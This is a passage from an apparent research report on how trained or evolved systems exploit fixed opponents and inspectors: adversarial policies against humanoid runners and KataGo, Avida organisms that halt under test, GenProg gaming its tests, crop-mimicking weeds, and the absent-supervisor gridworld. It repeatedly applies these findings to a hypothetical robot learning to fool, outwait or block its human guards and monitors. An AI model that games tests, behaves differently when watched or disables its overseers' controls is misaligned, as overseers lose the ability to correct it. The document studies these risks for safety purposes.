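Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and each driver can keep left or keep right. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and collide otherwise. Each convention is an equilibrium, because a driver who departed from it alone would cause a collision. A program trained only with copies of itself might settle on either one, perhaps because of a few random moves early in training. If it settles on keeping left, it will score perfectly in self-play, so its developers can't tell from the training score that it will collide with every person who keeps right.

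In a two-player zero-sum game with several equilibria, each player can choose a different one and their strategies will still form an equilibrium together. Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand Game to show that this can fail with more than two players. Each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Equal spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to space the players equally. If each player independently picks one of these arrangements and takes a place in it, the resulting positions will probably not be equally spaced.

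With more than two players, opponents can also help one another at the program's expense. The theorem therefore did not guarantee that Pluribus would win, and Brown and Sandholm rely on its results instead. Pluribus may have succeeded because six-player poker gives players few reasons to coordinate.

Self-play has produced worse partners in games that depend on coordination. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) cites Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players exchange limited hints, and Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances. In both, self-play agents can develop conventions that work well among themselves but transfer poorly to play with people. This happens because many ways of playing achieve a high score, and the score doesn't indicate which of them people use.

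### Driving among copies

Driving involves both avoiding others and coordinating with them. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy entirely in a simulator called Gigaflow, without recordings of human driving. The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres, equivalent to 9,500 years of experience, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

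A single network controlled all the moving vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, up to 150 in each simulated world. To prevent them from all behaving alike, the researchers gave each one its own reward weights. Some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. Each driver received only its own weights. By design, up to 5% of the drivers were occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason.

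Unlike the main cooking-game learner, the Gigaflow policy has no memory. It chooses each action using only what it observes at that moment, including the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, so it cannot carry forward an estimate of another driver. It had to learn behaviour that worked reasonably well whoever the other drivers were.

The driving program still responds to other cars' behavior in sophisticated ways. In one test, it overtook a car ahead that stopped unexpectedly. In another, it turned round in the road if an oncoming car stopped, and drove round the block if the car kept coming.

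Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three standard benchmarks without further training, and it beat the best previous result on each. On Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios, and the researchers judged that it was at fault and could have avoided the collision in only five. On nuPlan, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, none of which they attributed to its driving. They describe these tests as taking place among human drivers, but the traffic contained only limited traces of human behaviour:

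- In CARLA, programs with hand-written rules controlled the other vehicles.
- In nuPlan, the other cars started from positions recorded in real traffic. A simple formula then controlled their speed while they followed the centre of the lane. Pedestrians repeated their recorded movements and did not react to anything.
- In Waymax, the other cars followed paths that human drivers had taken, but a formula again controlled their speed.

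No person in these tests could react to the policy, become confused by it or try to exploit it. The nuPlan result is also less impressive than it may appear, because *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) found that a planner that mostly followed its lane and checked for collisions could get close to the best possible score on that benchmark.

The Gigaflow policy averaged 17.5 years of driving, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents when the researchers filled the roads with copies of it, all set to prioritise safety. This is strong evidence that the copies had learned to coordinate with one another, but it is only weak evidence of how well they would drive among people.

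### Traffic rules without human examples

The policy's designers gave it much information about human conventions through the reward. It lost reward for running red lights and stop signs, and gained reward for staying centred in and aligned with its lane. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine reward terms that the designers had to tune individually. They argue that a program rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

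In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained similar policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with a reward that did not penalize ignoring stop signs. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they reviewed in CARLA, there was no other vehicle the policy needed to deal with. In another 24%, the policy stopped for another vehicle but not at the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. This is some evidence that self-play taught the policy to give way, at least most of the time, but not to stop for a sign at an empty junction.

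The policy also learned to get around a rule that the reward did enforce. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised any vehicle that crossed it. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected, the policy had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. It could avoid the penalty without representing the people who wrote the rule or their reasons for it.

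These policies did much worse overall than Gigaflow's, with a driving score of about 30 on one set of CARLA routes, compared with 93. But their networks were about a tenth of the size, and they had not trained on CARLA's maps. Neither project used human driving data, so the lack of it cannot explain the gap.

### Adding a little human driving

Distelzweig and colleagues compared self-play with other methods in 1,000 difficult scenarios from real traffic. They scored each planner from 0 to 100, once with self-play drivers controlling the surrounding vehicles and once with those vehicles repeating the movements recorded from their human drivers.

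| Planner | Self-play traffic | Replayed human traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 38.8 |
| SMART, which imitates human driving | 33.3 | 37.7 |
| PDM, based on rules | 29.1 | 20.6 |
| IDM, based on simpler rules | 20.5 | 12.1 |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to the drivers they trained with. The table supports this only weakly, because the self-play policy lost 35% of its score when the traffic changed, while the two rule-based planners, which had not trained with any drivers, lost 29% and 41%. Replayed vehicles cannot brake or swerve to avoid a collision, so they are harder to drive among. However, SMART did better in replayed human traffic, which suggests that learning from human driving helps there, though it still did not outscore the self-play policy.

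Cornelisse and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training the same kind of self-play policy with and without human data. They first trained an imitation policy $\tau$ on a small amount of human driving. They then trained a new policy $\pi_\theta$ by self-play, with a penalty for departing from $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\big)\right].$$

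The first term is the ordinary loss for training by reward. The second measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in the situations $o$ that the new policy encounters, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the narrow-road example, even a weak preference for keeping right would steer self-play towards the human convention.

The policy trained without human data caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios when driving among replayed human traffic. The rate fell to 0.7% with 30 minutes of human driving data and to 0.6% with three hours. SMART, trained on 52 days of driving, had a rate of 1.6%. The policy therefore learned most of its skill through self-play, and a little human data corrected much of what it had learned wrongly about other drivers.

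The benefit was limited. With 30 minutes of data, the policy left the road in 1.4% of scenarios, compared with 0.6% without it, so the share of scenarios it completed without colliding or leaving the road barely changed, at 96.8% compared with 96.7%. The replayed drivers also couldn't respond to the policy, so the experiment measured whether the policy fitted in with recorded human movements, not whether people could coordinate with it.

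Other researchers have used a similar approach. Cornelisse and colleagues report that in Diplomacy, keeping self-play close to a policy learned from human games produced agents that coordinated better with people. *SPACeR* (2025) applies the idea to driving, using a large pretrained model to reward the learner for human-like behaviour. These methods narrow the gap by giving the learner information about how people behave, so they no longer test what self-play can learn without it. The driving experiments suggest that the learner may need only a little of this information.

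## Programs trained to beat one fixed opponent

Self-play prepares a program for opponents in general, and in a two-player zero-sum game an exact equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average to any of them. Researchers can also train a program to beat one particular opponent, which has finished its own training and no longer changes. They call the resulting program an adversarial policy and the opponent its victim. Such policies are a good test of whether a learner needs a concept of its overseer to defeat her, because their training rewards the use of any information about the opponent that helps them win.

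### How a fixed opponent becomes part of the environment

In a two-player game with state $s$, the adversary takes action $a$ and the victim takes action $b$. The rules determine $T(s' \mid s, a, b)$, the probability that the next state is $s'$. If both players are learning, the adversary's problem keeps changing, because the victim may respond differently to the same state over time.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, removed this difficulty by holding the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ fixed. In state $s$, the victim then takes action $b$ with a probability that never changes, so we can average over its actions:

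$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi_\nu(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

The victim's action does not appear on the left-hand side. The adversary's reward can be averaged over the victim's actions in the same way. This leaves a one-player problem with states, actions, probabilities and rewards, which the adversary can solve with the same methods as a learner alone in its environment.

Suppose the warehouse robot has to block either the north exit or the south exit each night. The guard checks one exit per night, the north with probability 0.7 and the south with probability 0.3, and switches the robot off if she finds it there. For the robot, she is again equivalent to a faulty fuse at each exit that fails at that exit's rate. If the robot tries each exit on 20 nights, it has a more than 99% chance of finding that the south exit is safer. But if the guard then reverses her habit, the south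 exit becomes the worse choice, and nothing the robot has learned would have helped it predict the change.

An adversary that plays the same victim in every game also doesn't need to estimate that victim's traits. The cooking-game learner benefited from remembering its partner's speed because its partners differed. The adversary can instead store what works against its one victim in its weights.

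If the victim has a memory, its next action depends on what it has observed earlier, so its memory is a part of the state that the adversary cannot see. Keeping track of what the victim has observed could therefore help the adversary. Some of Gleave and colleagues' victims had a memory, but the victim in their best-known result did not.

The one-player problem can be much easier than the original game. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by self-play. The researchers trained separate programs to exploit frozen copies of Solly, and a compact network was enough for these programs because their opponents never changed. They did well against a copy from early in Solly's training, but later copies were increasingly hard to exploit.

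### The blocker that never stands up

Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries to beat simulated humanoid robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion timesteps. Each adversary trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. It could observe the positions of its opponent's joints but had no access to the opponent's network. It received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

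In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker, trained by self-play, won 47% of games against the runner. The adversarial blocker won 86% without standing up. It dropped to the ground and lay in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The adversary had found something more specific than strange behaviour to confuse the runner, since a blocker that moved at random and one that did not move at all each won less than 1% of games. In a penalty shootout, random and motionless goalkeepers won 30% to 50% of games, so the adversary's success there is less impressive.

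To find out how the fallen blocker won, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed reading of a typical starting position. They changed nothing else about the runner and used the same blockers. The table shows the percentage of games each blocker won.

| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner does not see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47 | 78 |
| Adversarial | 86 | 1 |

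The runner did worse when an ordinary blocker was hidden from it, but won 99% of games when the adversarial blocker was hidden. The adversary's posture was therefore producing observations to which the runner's network responded badly, rather than physically obstructing the runner. In most of the games studied, the adversary also caused more unusual activity in the victim's network than a randomly moving opponent did.

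Oversight involves the same trade-off that the runner faced. A guard who judges a robot only by a power meter cannot be misled by how it moves, but she will also miss most of what an honest robot would have shown her. The runner, likewise, needed to see ordinary blockers to get past them.

The attack did not always work so well. In a sumo game, a player that falls over loses, so the adversary could not lie down and learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. The adversary did much worse in a version with four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary having fewer joint positions with which to influence the victim's observations, though a four-legged body is presumably also harder to topple.

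Gleave and colleagues analysed the victims' internal activity but not the adversaries', so there is no direct evidence of what the adversaries represented. A conditioned response is enough to explain the results. The blocker might even do nearly as well with a fixed sequence of movements that ignored the runner. Its training selected postures that were followed by wins, just as the machine-designing learner's training selected layouts that were followed by uninterrupted production.

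### A search that consults the victim's network

The humanoid runners were clumsy by human standards, so their failures might have been due to poor training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. They capture a group of stones by surrounding it completely, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

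KataGo's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo can choose a move from these probabilities alone, or it can first search through possible continuations, with the amount of search measured in visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with more than 128 visits per move.

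When KataGo imagines its opponent's replies, it consults its own network. This makes sense in self-play, where the opponent is a copy, but it would give an adversary a wrong picture of a victim that plays differently. Wang and colleagues changed the search so that it works as follows:

1. On its own turns in the imagined game, the adversary picks a move using its own network's estimates, with some preference for moves it has explored less.
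2. On the victim's turns, it submits the position to the victim's network and draws a move from the probabilities that come back.
3. When it reaches a new position, its own network estimates the chance of winning from there, and this estimate updates the value of the moves that led to it.
4. After about 600 visits, it plays one of the moves it has explored most.

The researchers let the adversary query KataGo's network, so it did not have to learn to predict KataGo. The network is an explicit model of the opponent, and it is essentially exact when KataGo plays without search. This model is far from a general concept of an agent, since it contains only one opponent's responses.

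The adversary's network started with random weights and lost nearly all its games at first. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved. Once it could beat the latest version playing without search, they gradually increased KataGo's search.

Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against the latest KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's computing budget. It won by getting KataGo to pass. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row, and KataGo's network misjudged the score so badly that it passed when it was about to lose. In one sample of games, after its last move KataGo predicted, on average, that it would win by 135 points, but it was one move away from losing by 86.

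Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change. The first adversary lost every game against this version, so they trained another one. This one got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. The new adversary also beat the version of KataGo without the added rule. The table shows the new adversary's results when it used 600 visits per move.

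| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Searching more helps KataGo, but ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. In five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

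Training this adversary took 14% as much computing as training KataGo, but fewer than 2% as many games. Each game took more computing on average because many were against a victim that searched extensively. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing, already won 94% of games against the modified victim at 4,096 visits.

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. In everyday terms, KataGo had a false belief about the ring, and the adversary exploited it. But the adversary's search used only KataGo's move probabilities, not its estimate of who was winning. The adversary could learn that positions with a nearly complete ring tended to lead to wins without representing that KataGo misjudged them.

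### Beaten by beginners and copied by an expert

The ring adversary is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it earned a novice's ranking when Wang and colleagues let the public play against it online for a month. These players therefore can't be ranked in a single order of strength, because a beginner can beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo can beat the best professionals.

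In its games against people, the adversary's search still modeled its opponent as KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much, because the attacks often failed even against other versions of KataGo. For example, as the passing adversary became better at beating the latest version, its win rate against an earlier one fell to around 22%.

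The ring adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs, again while modelling both as KataGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players would almost never beat either program.

A human attacker did much better. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and used the ring strategy without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server, and beat it again after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 search visits per move.

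The contrast suggests that the weakness was general but the adversary's way of exploiting it was not. The expert learned from the games that programs of this kind misjudge rings, and he could combine that rule with his own skill at Go. Because the rule describes a class of opponents, it is close to what this report calls a trait estimate. To apply it, he had to recognize the same weakness in a program that made different moves, but he did not need a theory of what KataGo believed. The adversary's training did not reward recognizing the weakness in different programs, because all its victims were versions of KataGo.

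### When an accurate model of the victim helped

Wang and colleagues could vary how accurately the adversary modelled its victim. In the standard version, the adversary's search samples the victim's moves from the victim's network and ignores any search the victim does. In the exact version, it simulates the victim's whole search at every victim turn it considers. Simulating a victim that uses 100 visits makes the adversary's own search take about 100 times as much computation.

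The passing adversary did much better with an accurate model of its opponent. Against KataGo with eight visits per move, it won 88% of games with the exact model and 15% with the model that ignored search. Searching further with the inaccurate model did not close the gap. The benefit disappeared quickly as KataGo searched more. At 16 visits, the adversary won only 8% of games even with the exact model, because KataGo seldom made the mistake the attack depended on.

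The fully trained ring adversary gained nothing from the exact model against victims with up to 128 visits, because it was already winning too consistently to improve much. Wang and colleagues lacked the resources to test the exact model in full against victims that searched much more. An earlier, weaker version of the adversary did gain from the exact model and won all of its test games.

Some evidence suggests that a more accurate model of the victim would also help against stronger victims. The ring adversary lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, five of them after making a mistake in a winning position. When the researchers had it simulate some of the victim's search in those five positions, it found the winning move every time, although this took anywhere from 10 to 100,000 simulated visits. In some lost games, the adversary's inaccurate model predicted that KataGo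 would leave the ring undefended, so the adversary delayed the capture and KataGo rescued its stones.

An adversary therefore needs to know less about its victim when its trap is more reliable. A crude model is enough if the victim will walk into the trap whether or not it thinks carefully, but if the victim may notice the danger at any moment, the adversary has to predict when. For the panel over the stop button, a crude model of the inspectors is enough while they are not looking for panels. Once they start looking, the adversary has to predict when they will notice it.

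### Defences against adversaries that keep training

The obvious defence is to train the victim against the adversary that beats it. When Gleave and colleagues did this with the humanoid runner, the fallen blocker's win rate dropped from 87% to about 10%. But a new adversary, trained against the improved runner, won at least as often as the first had. It lay on the ground and tripped the runner, so the defence had at least forced the adversary to make physical contact. A runner retrained only against the adversary also lost its ability to deal with an ordinary blocker.

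KataGo's developer made a similar attempt in December 2022, starting a small fraction of the program's self-play games from positions that contained rings. This eventually stopped the original adversary almost completely. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the strengthened KataGo at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the training on ring positions, which had continued for much longer by then. The second was nine rounds of training a new adversary and then training KataGo to resist it.

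The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays as well as the best humans when it searches enough.

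In each case, they trained fresh adversaries against the finished victim.

| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
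| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, the adversary got KataGo to give up two stones where a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented KataGo from recapturing. Training this adversary took 6% as much computing as training its victim. Training the ring attack against the nine-round victim took less than 5%, though the table shows that this attack failed against a victim that searched more.

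The vision transformer result makes it unlikely that the convolutional network causes the error. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play does. A program that plays only copies of itself may rarely encounter rings, and when it does, its opponent evaluates them wrongly too, so training doesn't reveal the error.

Each of the nine victims learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained against, at a moderate level of search, and kept its resistance to earlier ones. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks used 18 times as much computing as defending against them. But stopping a known attack did not protect the victim from the next variation, even when a human would barely notice the difference. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

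More recent networks have not yet faced this kind of test. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers and reduced the original ring adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. According to an earlier version of the paper, *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), these figures come from 720 games that began from 24 openings with a ring already on the board. The researchers trained both the new network and the comparison network on human games and did not retrain the adversary against either. The improvement is therefore against a fixed attack, which Tseng and colleagues had found comparatively easy to defend against.

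Similar weaknesses occur in other games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in the fighting game *Street Fighter* where exploiters trained against frozen players until the exploiters stopped improving. Players trained against a varied population of opponents were generally harder to exploit than those trained in the single-player game, but the researchers conclude that with existing methods it is still hard to produce a player that nobody can exploit.

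An adversary can also harm a victim by limiting its actions rather than confusing it. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), the adversary made some of the victim's actions unavailable, mostly in small poker games. Removing actions the adversary chose did 2.2 times as much damage as removing random ones in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. The victims did not recover with further training. This may be the more relevant threat for an overseer. Training could teach the robot, through the same correlation between actions and rewards, which door, switch or radio the guard depends on most, and the robot could then block her access to it instead of confusing her.

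Training a victim against adversaries works best when one side's loss is the other's gain. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) explains why it fails in cooperative games. The adversary tries to minimize the victim's reward, and it can always do this by refusing to cooperate. The victim then loses whatever it does and learns nothing useful. A company that tried to prepare its guards by training a robot to make them fail could have the same problem. The robot might wreck the warehouse, which would teach the guards little about a robot that was trying to do its job.

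### Which conditions would hold for a human overseer

These attacks depended on a victim that did not change, a very large number of attempts and a clear signal of success. The case for worrying about similar attacks on human overseers depends on how many of these conditions would hold there.

People, unlike fixed opponents, can adapt. A guard who has been fooled once may change her routine and warn her colleagues. Tseng and colleagues recommend roughly the same defense, suggesting victims that keep updating while an adversary tries to exploit them. Even programs designed to exploit weak opponents are usually trained on the assumption that those opponents will not adapt, which Murgoci and colleagues describe as standard.

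But much of an overseer's work may be fixed even if she is not. The inspection checklist and the position of the stop button may stay the same for years. An automated monitor, like KataGo, is a frozen network unless somebody retrains it. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Freezing the model also lets an adversary train against an opponent that does not change.

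The number of attempts needed is a more serious obstacle for the adversary. The ring adversary needed about a million games. A robot that met its guard once a night would take nearly 2,800 years to play that many, though 10,000 robots that pooled their experience would take 101 nights. Exploiting a simple weakness takes far fewer attempts. The robot that chose between two exits needed only 40 nights, because it had two options and the guard had a strong habit.

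Failed attempts have worse consequences outside a game. The ring adversary could lose thousands of times without penalty, and the researchers gave it a series of weaker victims to practise on. If the guard keeps catching a robot at the fire exit, someone will probably take the robot off that job long before it finds an exploit. However, the robot might be able to practise on inexperienced or inattentive guards, and people may not intervene if its attempts look like ordinary accidents.

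An overseer is more likely to give the learner a signal of success than to meet the other conditions. Gleave and colleagues' adversaries learned from a single reward at the end of each game. A learner that loses reward whenever someone stops it gets a signal at least as clear. Staff could make the signal less clear by recording problems and acting on them months later, but the problems could continue in the meantime.

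The adversary in Go also had a copy of its victim to query. Nobody can query a guard's brain in arbitrary situations, but a learner might instead use a predictor trained on records of what guards do. Wang and colleagues describe a version of their attack that predicts the victim's moves with a separately trained network. They expect that training this network from random weights would take a very large number of games. A predictor of human overseers might not have to start from random weights, since language models already contain a great deal of information about how people behave.

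A learner could then practise against the predictor any number of times, and the predictor would not adapt or alert anyone. Any exploit the learner found would work on people only if they shared the predictor's weakness. Experiments with human targets can test whether they do.

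## Evolving populations that escape inspection without any mind

The adversaries that beat KataGo and the humanoid runner had networks that could, in principle, have learned to represent their opponents. A field of weeds or a collection of very short programs has no such capacity. If such a population still becomes harder for an inspector to catch, it does so without any concept of the inspector.

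### How removal changes a population

Suppose the machine company stops using a learner and copies its existing machines instead. Half have an exposed cable and half have a covered one. Each month the staff inspect every machine and scrap the ones that look wrong. They scrap an exposed machine with probability 0.5 and a covered one with probability 0.1. The company then replaces the scrapped machines with copies of the survivors, in proportion to how many of each type are left.

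An exposed machine has a $0.5^{10}$, or 0.1%, chance of surviving ten inspections, and a covered one has a $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, chance. After ten rounds, covered machines therefore make up 99.7% of the total. If $q_n$ is their share after $n$ rounds, then

$$\frac{q_n}{1-q_n} = \frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^n.$$

Each inspection multiplies the odds that a machine has a cover by 1.8. Even if only one machine in 1,000 had a cover at the start, 26% would have one after ten rounds and 99% after twenty.

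In the same way, a predictor can update the odds that a chess player is strong, but it stores the result. In the evolving population, the mix of machines comes to reflect what the staff notice, although no single machine contains a record of the staff.

Stricter inspection can make matters worse. If the staff scrap 90% of exposed machines and still only 10% of covered ones, each round multiplies the ratio of covered to exposed machines by 9, and three rounds have more effect than ten did before. The mix would stay the same if they scrapped both at the same rate, however high, or if nobody had ever built a covered machine ($q_0 = 0$).

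### Digital organisms that stopped under test

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, ran into this problem by accident. The story appears in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs. Ofria worked with Avida, software in which short strings of commands copy themselves with occasional random errors. Avida gives these "organisms" numbers, and those that process the numbers in useful ways copy themselves faster (Discover, 2005).

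Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations. Gains in speed complicated the picture, so he tried to block them:

1. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused.
2. It put the mutant in a separate test environment and measured how fast it replicated.
3. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it.
4. Otherwise, the mutant stayed in the population.

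Replication rates held steady at first and then rose. Ofria eventually realized that the test environment supplied the same numbers every time. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. A mutant that made no copies during the test did not appear faster than its parent, so the system kept it, and it could then replicate faster in the main environment.

This probably happened in two stages. First, a mutation that halts an organism on the test numbers passes the test, because the mutant is slower there than its parent. Then its descendants make no copies during the test, however fast they copy themselves elsewhere, so every later mutation that speeds up copying passes too.

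Ofria told Discover that the organisms had learned to "play dead", but this requires only a command whose effect depends on the input. The behavior was a conditioned response to a set of numbers rather than to Ofria.

His first countermeasure was to draw the test numbers from the same random distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. Organisms now sometimes skipped the tasks that sped them up. An organism that performs a task half the time has an even chance of passing the test, and if it passes, it can replicate faster than its parent.

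These organisms no longer responded to the test, so an auditor who compared their behaviour under test with their behaviour elsewhere would have found no difference. A population whose behaviour varies at random can therefore pass a short test without reacting to it.

Testing each mutant more often would help, but only up to a point. An organism that performs the task with probability $p$ has a $(1-p)^k$ chance of not performing it in any of $k$ independent tests. For $p = 0.5$ and ten tests, this is about one in 1,000. For $p = 0.1$, it is still 35%, though the organism would also gain less from the task.

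Ofria's final countermeasure worked. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors, so an organism could survive only by doing what he wanted. Overseers of an AI will often find this hard to imitate. Ofria could observe every act of replication, and a fast replicator did no harm before he deleted it. If overseers wait to see what an AI does outside the test, it may do harm before they can stop it.

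The story is an anecdote, without counts of runs or generations, but Lehman and colleagues also describe similar behavior in GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving it. When researchers limited the processor time that candidate programs could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, using none. When the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list.

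### Weeds that came to resemble rice

Weeds face human inspectors rather than the simple programs in the previous cases. Asian farmers have traditionally weeded their rice paddies by hand, pulling up whatever doesn't look like rice. In the 1930s, the Soviet botanist Nikolai Vavilov proposed that weeds come to resemble crops through adaptive evolution, and biologists now call this Vavilovian mimicry.

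Barnyard grass is one of the worst weeds in rice. In *Genomic evidence of human selection on Vavilovian mimicry* (2019), Ye, Tang and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 328 samples from the Yangtze River basin and compared plants that resembled rice with plants that did not. According to Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019), barnyard grass on dry farmland tends to sprawl and has red or purple stem bases. In paddies it grows upright, with green stem bases and compact leaves, and resembles rice most closely as a seedling.

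The researchers grew the weeds side by side to check that these differences were not due only to where each plant had been growing. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, a team member's account of the fieldwork, describes planting more than 800 samples in an experimental paddy in 2017, with three replicates of each. The team repeated the experiment with about 250 of the samples the next year.

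Ye and colleagues estimate that the mimics split from the other plants about 1,000 years ago. The mimics had less genetic diversity, and the researchers found signs of selection in genome regions containing 87 genes thought to affect the plant's shape. One of these, *LAZY1*, controls the angle at which side shoots grow.

The low diversity alone would be weak evidence of selection, because it could also mean that a few plants had founded the paddy population. But a small founding group should reduce diversity throughout the genome, and the signs of selection were concentrated in particular regions. The cause of the selection can't be determined from these regions. Upright plants might compete better for light among dense rice. Green stem bases are harder to explain that way, and a resemblance that is strongest in seedlings is consistent with selection by people pulling up the weed when it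 is young.

The date also fits, as Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight* notes that under the Song dynasty the region's population was growing rapidly and a new variety of rice allowed two harvests a year, which may have led farmers to weed more intensively. In the southern Mississippi valley, where farmers use machines, common barnyard grass is a major weed but the mimic never became widespread. Kenneth Olsen, who co-wrote the study, suspects this is because nobody there weeds by hand. The two regions differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

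More direct evidence that an inspector can produce mimicry comes from an experiment with another weed. Coleman, in *Opportunities and constraints for image-based weed recognition in large-scale production systems*, selected annual ryegrass for its resemblance to wheat. Two generations were enough to produce heritable change, with a heritability $h^2$ of 0.43. In the standard formula for selective breeding,

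$$R = h^2 S,$$

$S$ is how far the chosen parents differ from the average, and $R$ is how far their offspring do. If the parents scored 10 points above average for resemblance to wheat, their offspring would score about 4.3 points above it. The inspector in these experiments was an image-recognition algorithm, according to GROW's *Weed Look-Alikes Could Pose Threat to Camera-Based Weed Detection*. The experiments show that selection for resemblance can work quickly, but not that this happened in the paddies.

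Coleman is concerned about new sprayers that use cameras to find weeds, because they will inspect far more land, and more often, than the farmers whose weeding changed barnyard grass. Eugene Law, a weed ecologist, replies that machines can also use infrared and other light that people cannot see, so a weed that matches the crop only in shape and colour might still stand out. Coleman also warns against using one algorithm to guide both tillage and spraying, since a plant it mistakes for wheat escapes both. A company that relies on one automated monitor for all its checks on an AI would have the same weakness.

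### The absent supervisor

Selection of this kind removes individuals, whereas training by reward changes a single learner. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested whether such a learner would behave differently without supervision. The learner earned 50 points for reaching a goal across a small grid and lost 1 point for each step. The shortest path crossed a yellow square. In half of the episodes, chosen at random, a marker showed that a supervisor was present, and the learner lost 30 points if it stepped on the square. In the other episodes there was no penalty. The designers wanted the learner to avoid the square every time, so they kept a separate score, hidden from the learner, that applied the 30-point penalty whether or not the supervisor was present.

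*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) reports that the short path earns a total of 47 points without the supervisor and 17 with it, while the long path always earns 41. The averages for three policies follow from these totals.

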